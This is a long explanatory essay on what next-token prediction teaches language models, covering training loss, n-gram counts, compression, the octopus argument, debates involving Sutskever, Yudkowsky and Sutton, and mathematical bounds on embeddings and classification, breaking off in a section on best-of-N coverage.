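# What next-token prediction teaches a language model beyond predicting text

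## How a model is trained to fill in missing text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and returns probabilities for the pieces of text that could fill a gap in it. To set most of the parameters, engineers take text that people have already written, hide part of it, compute the probability the model gives to the hidden part, and adjust the parameters to raise that probability. Nobody labels the text for grammar, facts or correct answers. Yet models trained this way write grammatical prose, name the authors of books, do arithmetic and, when trained on molecules written as text, learn some chemistry. Researchers still disagree about how such a simple task produces these abilities and how far the abilities extend beyond the training text.

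A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens roughly match words. In other languages, they tend to be smaller. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows a 12-word German sentence that comes to 27 tokens.

### Two ways of hiding text

Take the sentence "The chef put the cake in the oven", and suppose that each word is one token.

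Next-token prediction goes through a sentence such as "The chef put the cake in the oven" from left to right. Given "The", the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the correct token is "chef". Given "The chef", the correct token is "put", and so on, so the sentence's eight tokens provide seven predictions. Some are much harder than others. After "The chef put the", the model has to spread its probability over knives, pans, lids and hundreds of other things, so "cake" can get only a small share. After "The chef put the cake in the", few candidates remain, and "oven" can get a large one.

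Masked-token prediction hides a token in the middle and leaves the rest in place, as in "The chef put the ___ in the oven". The words to the right of the gap also help, narrowing the candidates to things that go into ovens. The best-known model of this kind is Google's BERT. To train it, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random for prediction. They replaced most of these with a placeholder, but put a random token in 10% of the chosen positions and left another 10% unchanged, because the placeholder would never appear when the model was in use.

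In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) describes both next-token prediction and filling in missing text as estimating the probability of a target token given its context. The context is the preceding tokens in the first case and the visible tokens around the gap in the second. For both, the correct answers come from the text itself.

BERT fills in missing text using the context on both sides, whereas OpenAI's first GPT model predicted from left to right. Devlin and colleagues built one version of BERT to the same size as GPT. After further training on each of a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT averaged 79.6 and GPT 75.1. BERT had also trained on a second task, judging whether one sentence really followed another, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the right-hand context. Left-to-right models have the advantage of being able to write text, by drawing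 a token from the predicted probabilities, appending it to the text, and predicting again.

### The loss and how it changes the model

The score that training tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the true token at the $t$-th scored position, $c_t$ is its context, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $T$ is the number of scored positions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. The loss is 3.00 nats at a probability of 0.05 and zero at a probability of 1. The average of the first two losses is 1.84 nats, and raising *e* to that power gives the model's perplexity, about 6.3. This means the average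 loss is the same as if the model had been choosing among 6.3 equally likely tokens at each position.

The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. A false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one, and if the text repeatedly follows "The professor said that" with "he", a model lowers its loss by learning that pattern too. During training, the context $c_t$ always comes from the real text, so even if the model gave "chef" a tiny probability, its next prediction still starts from "The chef". When the model generates text, each new token depends on tokens it has already produced. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) stresses that these two procedures, both called next-token prediction, need to be distinguished.

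Gradient descent uses the loss to adjust the model's parameters. For each batch of text, the computer calculates the loss, then works out in which direction and how steeply it would change if each parameter moved slightly. Backpropagation, a method that runs backwards through the network, finds all these slopes together. The computer then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), which describes a forerunner of today's systems, gives the step for one word as $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \varepsilon\,\partial \log p/\partial\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. This rule contains nothing specific to grammar or facts about the world, but many sentences share the same parameters, so a step taken for one sentence shifts the predictions for others.

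Most current models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers. In each layer, every position then compares its list with those at other positions, converts the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to its own list. This operation is called attention, and the lists it produces are the model's internal representations. In BERT, each position can use information from both sides, but in a next-token model it can use only its own and what lies to its left, because the token to be predicted is on its right. At the last "the" of the example sentence, the model can therefore use information from "cake" and "chef", and could do so even if those words were several pages earlier. Jurafsky and Martin describe attention units in trained models that link a direct object to its verb, or "her"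 to the earlier mention of the same person, although the training text had no labels for either relation.

### Why counting word sequences fails

A much simpler way to predict the next word is to count word pairs. The numbers below, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, come from 9,332 queries to an old restaurant-information system in Berkeley. Each cell shows how often the word at the top followed the word on the left.

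| | to | eat | chinese | food | lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **want** | 608 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **eat** | 2 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 42 |
| **chinese** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 1 |

Dividing the count in a cell by the total count of the word on the left gives a probability. The word "chinese" occurs 158 times and "food" follows it 82 times, so the probability of "food" after "chinese" is 82/158, or 0.52. If a collection of text contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers", the table gives that good phrase a probability of zero and an infinite loss. The crudest fix is to add one to every count. This lowers the probability of "food" after "chinese" from 0.52 to 0.052, and it gives every word that never followed "chinese" the same probability of 0.00062, whether or not the resulting phrase makes sense.

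Longer sequences help up to a point. On a test set from the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. Using one preceding word reduced it to 170, and using two reduced it to 109. But as sequences get longer, the number of possible ones grows far faster than any collection of text could. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct. Those distinct words could form about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which never appear in his works. A table of the four-word sequences that do appear has only six continuations for "It cannot be", and text generated from it starts to repeat Shakespeare verbatim. The better remedies for missing sequences fall back on shorter ones. Bengio and colleagues describe this as gluing together short overlapping pieces of the training text. These methods don't use similarities between words, except in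 variants that first sort words into classes.

The network they trained does use it, by giving each word a list of 30 to 100 numbers and computing the next-word probabilities as a smooth function of those lists. Suppose the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". If "cat" and "dog" have similar lists, and so do "bedroom" and "room", then the training step that makes this sentence more probable also makes "A dog was running in a room" more probable, along with many similar sentences that nobody has ever written. The lists start out uninformative, and training makes them similar for words that occur in similar surroundings, since those words are useful for similar predictions. On two collections of text, the network beat the best count-based models of the day. Mixing its predictions with those from a table of three-word sequences improved them further, so the counts still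 contained information that the network had not captured.

### From Shannon to GPT

People used prediction to study language before machines could predict it well. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, correcting each mistake before the next guess. The person got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon's explanation was that speakers of a language unconsciously know a great deal about its statistics, including its idioms and grammar. Distant context also helped. Shannon estimated the uncertainty of English at about 2.3 bits per letter (a bit is 0.69 nats) when counting only effects that span up to eight letters. When the guesser knew the preceding hundred letters, the estimate fell to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. That range is rough because it comes from human guesses on a hundred samples of one book, but the drop is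 large, and a table of short sequences cannot capture it.

Fill-the-gap tests, the ancestor of masked-token prediction, date from 1953. Linguists, above all Noam Chomsky, then argued forcefully against statistical models of language, and the approach revived only from the mid-1970s, in speech recognition at IBM. The first GPT and BERT both appeared in 2018, when the usual practice was still to pretrain a model, then train it again for each task. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI showed that people could often skip the second step by typing a question and letting the model continue. GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), modern large models still typically learn by minimising next-token loss on massive collections of text. Scale has changed most. The larger BERT had 340 million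 parameters and trained on 3.3 billion words, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

### Base models and the products made from them

The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, is prediction on a large body of text, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which sometimes amounts to answering a question. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the most likely continuation is "Charles", and then "Darwin", because the web is full of question lists with answers. But an early GPT model, prompted with "Translate to French: The small dog", produced "The small dog crossed the road" instead of a translation.

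Chat assistants and agents have also gone through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, but on a collection of instructions and good responses, with only the response scored. Preference alignment shows the model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works through problems in a field such as mathematics, and an automatic check rewards correct answers, whether or not they match text that someone wrote. So when an assistant or agent solves a hard puzzle, we can't conclude from that alone that pretraining taught it the skill.

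### The score, the mechanism and the behaviour

"It just predicts the next token" can describe how engineers trained a model, how the network works inside, or what it does for its users. Consider a base model that continues "12 + 30 =" with "42". Training scored only the probability the model gave to the next token. The user sees a correct sum whether the network memorized the line, which surely appears somewhere on the web, or learned a procedure for adding.

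Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that reducing language models to next-token prediction leaves some of their behavior unexplained. If one system is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot help with whisking an egg. The training text does explain this, but then the objective alone does not settle what a model has learned, so the model is not "just" a next-token predictor. The paper also argues that later training can change a language model's function, as Play-Doh's function changed when people redeveloped it from a wallpaper cleaner. This argument is less useful here because it does not apply to base models. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not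 Its Species* (2026) calls the overemphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels" and holds that humans are predictors of sense data on the same levels as AI. One can accept the separation of levels without the comparison to people.

### Three meanings of "beyond the statistics of the text"

The claim that a model has, or has not, gone beyond the statistics of its text runs together three different achievements.

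The weakest is handling unseen strings, which means giving sensible probabilities to sentences that were not in the training text. The 2003 network already did this in the example about cats and dogs. Any useful language model must do it, because people have written only a small fraction of the possible sentences.

A model can also learn more than which words tend to appear near each other. Who "she" refers to, or whether a locked door in a story is still locked, may depend on something hundreds of words earlier and on how several facts combine. A table of neighbouring words can't capture these long-range patterns, but they are still statistical. They are part of the training distribution, the probabilities with which the process behind the text produces each possible text, and learning them lowers the model's loss. The descriptions "it's all statistics" and "it follows the plot" can therefore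 both be right.

In the most demanding sense, a model has learned a rule only if it also gets the right answer on out-of-distribution inputs, those that the process behind the training text would rarely or never produce and on which the training distribution gives no guidance. Suppose no sum in the training text has more than five digits. The rule "add the numbers" and the rule "add the numbers if they have at most five digits, otherwise write 0" then give identical predictions on every line, so they have the same loss. Which of them a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when the data allow several. To find out which it learned, one has to test it on longer sums or examine its internal computations.

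## Arguments about what good prediction requires

Two different methods of addition can give the same loss on every line of the training text, so we cannot tell from a low loss alone which one a network has learned. Some researchers respond that fewer methods remain possible as prediction improves, because past some point a model can get better only by modelling whatever produced the text. Others think text lacks something that better prediction cannot provide.

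### Naming the culprit

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, made the optimistic case the day after GPT-4 came out, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Take a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and announces that the name of the person who committed the crime is... The model has to predict the next word. Sutskever holds that the better a network predicts such words, the better it understands the text. Training may look like learning statistical correlations, but to compress those correlations really well, the network has to learn some representation of the process behind them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

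1. Some tokens depend on facts about the situation the text describes, such as who committed the murder.
2. A model that lacks information about those facts cannot predict these tokens as well as possible.
3. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes a model towards having that information.
4. A model with a low loss therefore represents the situation.

The first three steps are fairly safe. The fourth does not follow, because a model that can solve murders and one that can't could have almost the same loss. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and four suspects. A model that gives each suspect a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats on the culprit's name, and a model that has solved the case has a loss near zero. Averaged over the book, the difference is 0.000014 nats per token. Raising the probability of every token from 0.50 to 0.51 would reduce the loss by about 1,400 times as much.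 A model could also predict the name without working through the clues, since the culprit in such books is often the person who seemed least likely, and for a famous novel the training text probably includes a plot summary.

This calculation is a bit unfair to Sutskever. Keeping track of who knows what, and who is lying, helps predict dialogue throughout the book and in every other story, so training rewards it far more than it rewards the final deduction. Sutskever also treats the claim as a matter of degree, saying that the more accurately the network predicts, the more detail it learns about the world. That version is more plausible than step 4, but it assumes that the network exhausts the shortcuts while it can still improve.

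Rewriting mysteries would test Sutskever's argument. A researcher could change one clue in an unpublished story, and nothing else, so that a different person must be guilty. If models with lower loss switch to the new culprit more often, that supports the argument. If they keep naming whoever fits the genre, they are using genre conventions as a shortcut.

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's word "compress" has an exact meaning. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how any model that assigns probabilities to tokens can compress a file losslessly with a method called arithmetic coding. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part assigned to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the first token had a probability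 of 0.5 and the second 0.05, the interval left after two tokens has a width of 0.025. The encoder then sends a short binary number that identifies the final interval, and the receiver runs the same model and retraces the steps to recover the file.

A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 0.05 takes 4.3 bits. These are the losses of 0.69 and 3.00 nats from the earlier example, converted to bits. The whole encoded message is less than two bits longer than the sum of the losses, so lowering the cross-entropy loss and shortening the compressed file are the same task.

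Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the size of the model. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. Gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary compression programs.

| | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
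| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. It beats the others on either set of figures.)

The small transformer predicts Wikipedia better than gzip does, yet it more than doubles the size of the images. Chinchilla shrinks them, although it was trained on web text, code and books. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to pick up patterns from the data it is given, here 2,048 bytes at a time. So training on text gave the large model a skill that also works on other kinds of data, which a low loss on Wikipedia alone would not have guaranteed. But gzip cuts Wikipedia to a third of its size by finding repeated strings, without representing what the articles are about. Simple methods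 like this can achieve most of the available compression, and Sutskever's argument is about the remainder.

Chinchilla's compression result also depends on whether the model's own size is counted. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and including them raises the compressed size of Wikipedia from 8.3% of the original to 14,008%. A model that much bigger than the data could store all of it. In pretraining, the data is much bigger than the model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 0.8 terabytes, while its 15 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to 60 terabytes, or 5 if compressed as well as Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia. The model can't have memorized all of that, though it could have memorized the passages that recur most often.

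In theory, a perfect compressor finds the process behind the data, or predicts as well as if it had. The Solomonoff predictor averages the predictions of every possible computer program, giving shorter programs more weight. Its total loss on any text exceeds that of any given program by at most the length of that program. If a short program describes how the text arose, the predictor soon does about as well as that program. This guarantee covers only predictions, however, and no computer can run the Solomonoff predictor. Gradient descent adjusts one network of fixed size, so it might settle on a much worse predictor. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* gives a more practical guarantee that the next-token loss can fall further as long as some test can still tell the model's text from real text.

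### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, the communicative intents of speakers:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent involves an actual window. Training text contains expressions but no intents, and Bender and Koller argue that expressions alone don't carry enough signal for a model to learn which intent goes with which expression.

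In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send after similar-looking messages. A finds the praise meaningful only because A assumes it comes from a person with intentions. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and needs a weapon, and O has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

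Bender and Koller's argument contains two claims. The first, that form isn't meaning, follows from their definitions, so no test score could refute it. The second, that a learner with only form will fail a sensitive enough test, is open to evidence. Their bear example is no longer a good test, because a model trained on the web has read plenty of advice about bears, while O had read only two islanders' chat. A better test is their example of a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. A program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a model that could predict an unseen program's output would have learned a meaning relation from form alone. The training data would have to exclude comments and tests that reveal outputs, since these would supply meaning along with form.

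### Replies to the octopus

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived a prime number or a quark, and people understand these words mostly through their relations to other words. A model could learn such relations from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this reply together with one from Mandelkern and Linzen, who accept that words must refer to things but deny that each speaker needs contact with those things. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community that has used the name since his lifetime, and a model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to him in the same way.

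I find the conceptual-role reply stronger for "quark" than for "coconut", because someone who had only read about coconuts might still fail to recognise one on a beach. Colour words fall between the two. Sutskever says that text-only networks learn that red is more like orange than like blue, but need a lot of text to do so because visual information gets into text slowly. If a model's colour words are arranged as the colours are, then showing it which colours a few of the words name should let it work out the rest. If this worked, most of the missing relation between words and colours would have been in the text. Bender and Koller would be right about colours if the model had to be taught every word separately.

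Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that one could determine whether one sentence entails another from a model that had perfectly learned the probabilities of sentence pairs, provided that speakers behave as the theory assumes. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The theory assumes that speakers avoid saying needless things, so they will seldom follow "Rex is a poodle" with "Rex is a dog". A 2024 follow-up by Merrill and colleagues, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real models. It detected entailment well above chance, but only with the direction of the test reversed, which they attribute to people repeating and explaining themselves more than the theory allows. The models had learned something about meaning, but entailment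 is a relation between sentences, so Bender and Koller could still ask what connects those sentences to the world.

Researchers disagree about whether text alone can give a model some real understanding of language. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half said it could, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

### What the objective leaves open

Piantadosi and Hill observe that if meaning depends on how internal states relate to each other, nobody can determine it from a model's architecture, training data or objective. Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking why anyone who reduces a language model to a next-token predictor doesn't reduce it further, to a number cruncher. Their reason for not doing so is that the model's training scored tokens, and a thing's design history affects what it is. Later training can therefore justify a higher-level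 description of a chat assistant, just as Play-Doh became a toy after its makers reworked a wallpaper cleaner. Use alone would not justify a new description. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the paper still counts it as a water displacer because its makers seem never to have reworked the basic formula for that use.

Their other argument also applies to base models. It draws on the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. Some genes spread by copying themselves at the expense of the genome around them, and to explain the damage, a biologist has to describe both the gene and the organized genome it disrupts. Similarly, saying that a model predicts tokens explains how it assembles a paragraph but not the organization that makes the paragraph sensible. A full explanation has to include the network of associations between tokens that the model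 learned.

That seems right, and it allows for something richer than a table of word pairs inside the model, but it gives no reason to think it is there. Such a table also contains learned associations, and one built from baseball reports would do better on baseball than one built from recipes. The paper's comparison between training and evolution is also loose. The paper describes a learner that picks responses at random and strengthens the successful ones, whereas pretraining picks nothing and scores the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

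An Astral Codex Ten essay compares language models to people. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum thinks about neither, and a monk can choose celibacy. The essay's AI example is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks, a pure next-token task. The model tracks its position in the line with geometric shapes that it rotates to compare quantities, which is very different from looking up which token usually comes next.

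Comparing networks that reach the same loss on the same text would help test the claim that the training objective doesn't determine what a model is. A single pair with different internal methods would support the claim. Finding that such networks always work alike inside and make the same mistakes on unusual inputs would weaken it. The objective determines even less about a finished product, which may also use external tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites GeneGPT, which let a language model query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

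### Is human ability a ceiling?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so a perfect predictor of human text would not merely imitate people, mistakes included, and be no cleverer than they are. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With large enough primes, the author can still multiply them easily, but no known practical method can factor the product. Other text is harder to predict than to write without anyone intending it. For example, the results section of a scientific paper reports what its authors observed in an experiment, but a model has to predict those results. AGI Friday's *The Limits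 of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) makes the same point with doctors' case histories, which are much harder to predict than to write down.

So the loss can keep falling after a model has matched the people who wrote the text, which refutes the simplest argument for a ceiling. But this doesn't show that any model will get past human level. A network that can't factor large numbers incurs the loss on those digits, and getting a factor nearly right lowers the loss very little, so gradient descent has little signal to follow. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, even a defender of the argument accepts that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach. Another reader objects to the step from "the training task is a prediction task" to "GPTs are predictors", and Grzankowski and colleagues point to the same gap.

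A further problem is getting a model to use the ability it has learned. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to foresee their errors and reproduce them on stage without being prone to them herself. By the same reasoning, a base model continuing a weak student's homework should write weak homework, even if it could do better. In 2023 Sutskever suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one could avoid this by asking the model what a person of great insight and ability would do. This could work even if no such person exists, provided the network can extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. By November 2025 he sounded less confident about extrapolation, saying in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* episode that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

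A clean test of whether prediction alone can take a model beyond its sources needs a model trained only to predict, a skill with an objective score, and a known best performer in the training text. In a small-scale version of this test, a chess model outplayed the people whose games it learned from, which rules out their skill as a strict limit. It is harder to say how far a general model could exceed its sources by prediction alone. By 2024, a reader of Yudkowsky's post had already called that question academic, since companies also use synthetic data and other kinds of training.

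### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks next-token prediction is the wrong place to start. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argues that people have models of the world, and that mimicking people, as language models do, is different from having such a model. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. They also lack a goal, which he considers the essence of intelligence. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so there is no way to check what the model has supposedly learned.

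Patel replied that a model trained on next-token prediction does predict what comes next, then updates on the surprise. This is a fair description of pretraining, where the true token corrects the model at every step. Sutton answered that the token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. That distinction holds for a chat reply but mostly disappears for a results section, where the scientist's text reports what the world did. Sutton's argument is stronger for what happens after pretraining. A person who turns out to be wrong learns from it, whereas a model in use may adapt within a conversation but keeps the same parameters.

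They also disagreed about whether imitation is a useful start. Patel argued that it gives a model reasonable first attempts, which rewards can then improve, and that models which won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad plainly had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that start from human knowledge. The medals don't show what imitation alone achieves, since those models had also trained on rewards. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has since given language models some credit, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

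Researchers can test Sutton's main claim by asking both a base model and experts in the field to predict the results of experiments that came in after the model's training text ends. If Sutton is right, the model should do well only where the experts do, and should share their errors where they are wrong. If the model correctly predicts results that the experts get wrong, it has learned something about what happens as well as about what people say.

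## Mathematical results on what the objective rewards

Sutskever and Sutton disagree about what a model gains from predicting text well. Part of that question has a mathematical answer. One can prove what a perfect predictor would be like and, with more assumptions, what a nearly perfect one must learn. Real text and real networks only partly meet the assumptions, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

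### What a perfect predictor would be

Suppose that in the training distribution, "The chef put the cake in the" continues with "oven" 70% of the time, "fridge" 20% and "box" 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities still has a loss, because the preceding words don't determine the next one. Its average loss is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.80 nats, which is the entropy of the next word. A model that gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.89 nats. The extra 0.09 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the training distribution.

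The same split holds in general. If $p$ is the training distribution and $q$ is the model's distribution, then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce only the divergence. Because log *u* is never more than *u* − 1, the divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the model matches the training distribution. That distribution is therefore the ideal minimiser of the expected loss.

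No real network will match the ideal minimiser, which would put all its probability on the right factors on Yudkowsky's web page of products and factors, however large the product. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, study how close a transformer can come in an easier case. They assume that two things determine each next-token probability: a rule of language that all documents share, and a context particular to the document, such as friends meeting in a bar. They also assume that both vary smoothly, so that tokens with similar properties have similar effects.

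Under these assumptions, the divergence of a suitably sized transformer shrinks towards zero as documents become longer and more numerous, provided the vocabulary is large but much smaller than the number of documents. The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest possible training loss. As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, the assumed text is unrealistic because it can't give most tokens the near-zero probabilities they have in real sentences.

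### Tokens used in similar contexts

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that a model uses for it. Bengio and colleagues' network gave similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts. Wang proves that a model must do something like this to predict accurately.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. A model that estimates how likely "dog" is in each context also implicitly estimates which contexts "dog" tends to occur in. Wang splits the KL divergence into the model's error about how frequent each token is and its errors about the contexts of each token, weighted by the token's frequency. To achieve a low divergence, the model must therefore estimate the contexts of frequent tokens accurately. In a model with the usual output layer, these estimates depend on the token only through its embedding, so tokens with nearby embeddings get similar estimated contexts.

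Wang's result is a two-sided bound. If two tokens have close embeddings, their contexts can't differ by much, and if their embeddings are far apart, their contexts must differ by at least a certain amount. Wang measures the difference between contexts with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Both sides of the bound have an error margin of $\sqrt{\epsilon/p}$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's average KL divergence and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. With perfect prediction the margin disappears, and two tokens get the same embedding exactly when they occur in the same contexts with the same probabilities.

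This margin grows as tokens get rarer, so the bound stops constraining rare ones. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 nats. The margin is then 0.5 for a token that makes up 4% of the text, and 1 for a token that makes up 1%, which allows every possible Hellinger distance. For a word that makes up one token in 100,000, the bound would exclude nothing until the divergence fell below 0.00001 nats. Most content words are rare by this standard, so the theorem explains why the geometry should appear in an ideal model better than it explains the geometry of any actual model.

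In Wang's simulation, small transformers learned the geometry well before the theorem guaranteed that they would. Wang built an artificial language with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three, where the tokens in a group were interchangeable, and trained the networks on 500,000 next-token examples that did not identify the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true difference between contexts, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But the divergence never fell much below 0.074 nats. With an average token frequency of 1/48, that gives a margin of about 1.9, so the bound guaranteed nothing for a typical pair.

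The bound also assumes that the model's representations of contexts vary enough in every direction in which the embeddings differ. Otherwise two embeddings could be far apart in a direction that has no effect on the predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts also do not always have similar meanings. "Hot" and "cold" can fill many of the same gaps, so a model needs contexts that favor one over the other to distinguish them.

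### Classification as sentence completion

An early result connects the loss to a practical task. To decide whether a film review is favourable, one can append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities that a model gives to "good" and "boring". Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities can solve it in this way. They prove that for such a task, a model whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum has a classification loss of at most

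$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the loss that would remain even with the true probabilities, and $B$ is the largest weight needed in the sum. After a review with no prompt, the most likely next word might be "The", and "good" has little probability. The sum then needs large weights, which magnify the model's errors. Adding the prompt "This movie is" makes the useful words more likely, so smaller weights are enough.

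The remaining quantity, $\gamma$, measures how much of the training distribution resembles the task. With $B$ = 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the second term is 0.14 if the task uses the same text as pretraining. If the task uses film reviews and they make up a thousandth of the training distribution, the term rises to 4.5, which is a higher loss than a classifier would get by ignoring the review. The term is this large because the bound must hold even for a model that makes all its errors on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly.

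They tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2. A linear classifier that used the model's next-word probabilities for at most 30 chosen words judged the sentiment of film-review sentences with 82.6% accuracy, or 85.4% with a prompt. The choice of words mattered, because a classifier that used 768 random mixtures of all the next-word probabilities reached only 67.5%. But a classifier that used GPT-2's internal representations scored 87.5% without a prompt. Sentence completion explains much of this performance, but the representations also contain useful information that those few probabilities leave out.

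Wang extends this reasoning to labelling individual tokens. In "traveled to Jordan", most of the words that could replace "Jordan" are also places. If a model predicts these words well, its predictions are evidence that "Jordan" is a place here and not a person, even without a label.

### Average loss and the best of many answers

A user can also draw several answers from a model and keep the best, called best-of-N sampling, if the answers can be checked. This works only if the model gives a reasonable probability to a good answer for each question, even if a worse answer is more likely.

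Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

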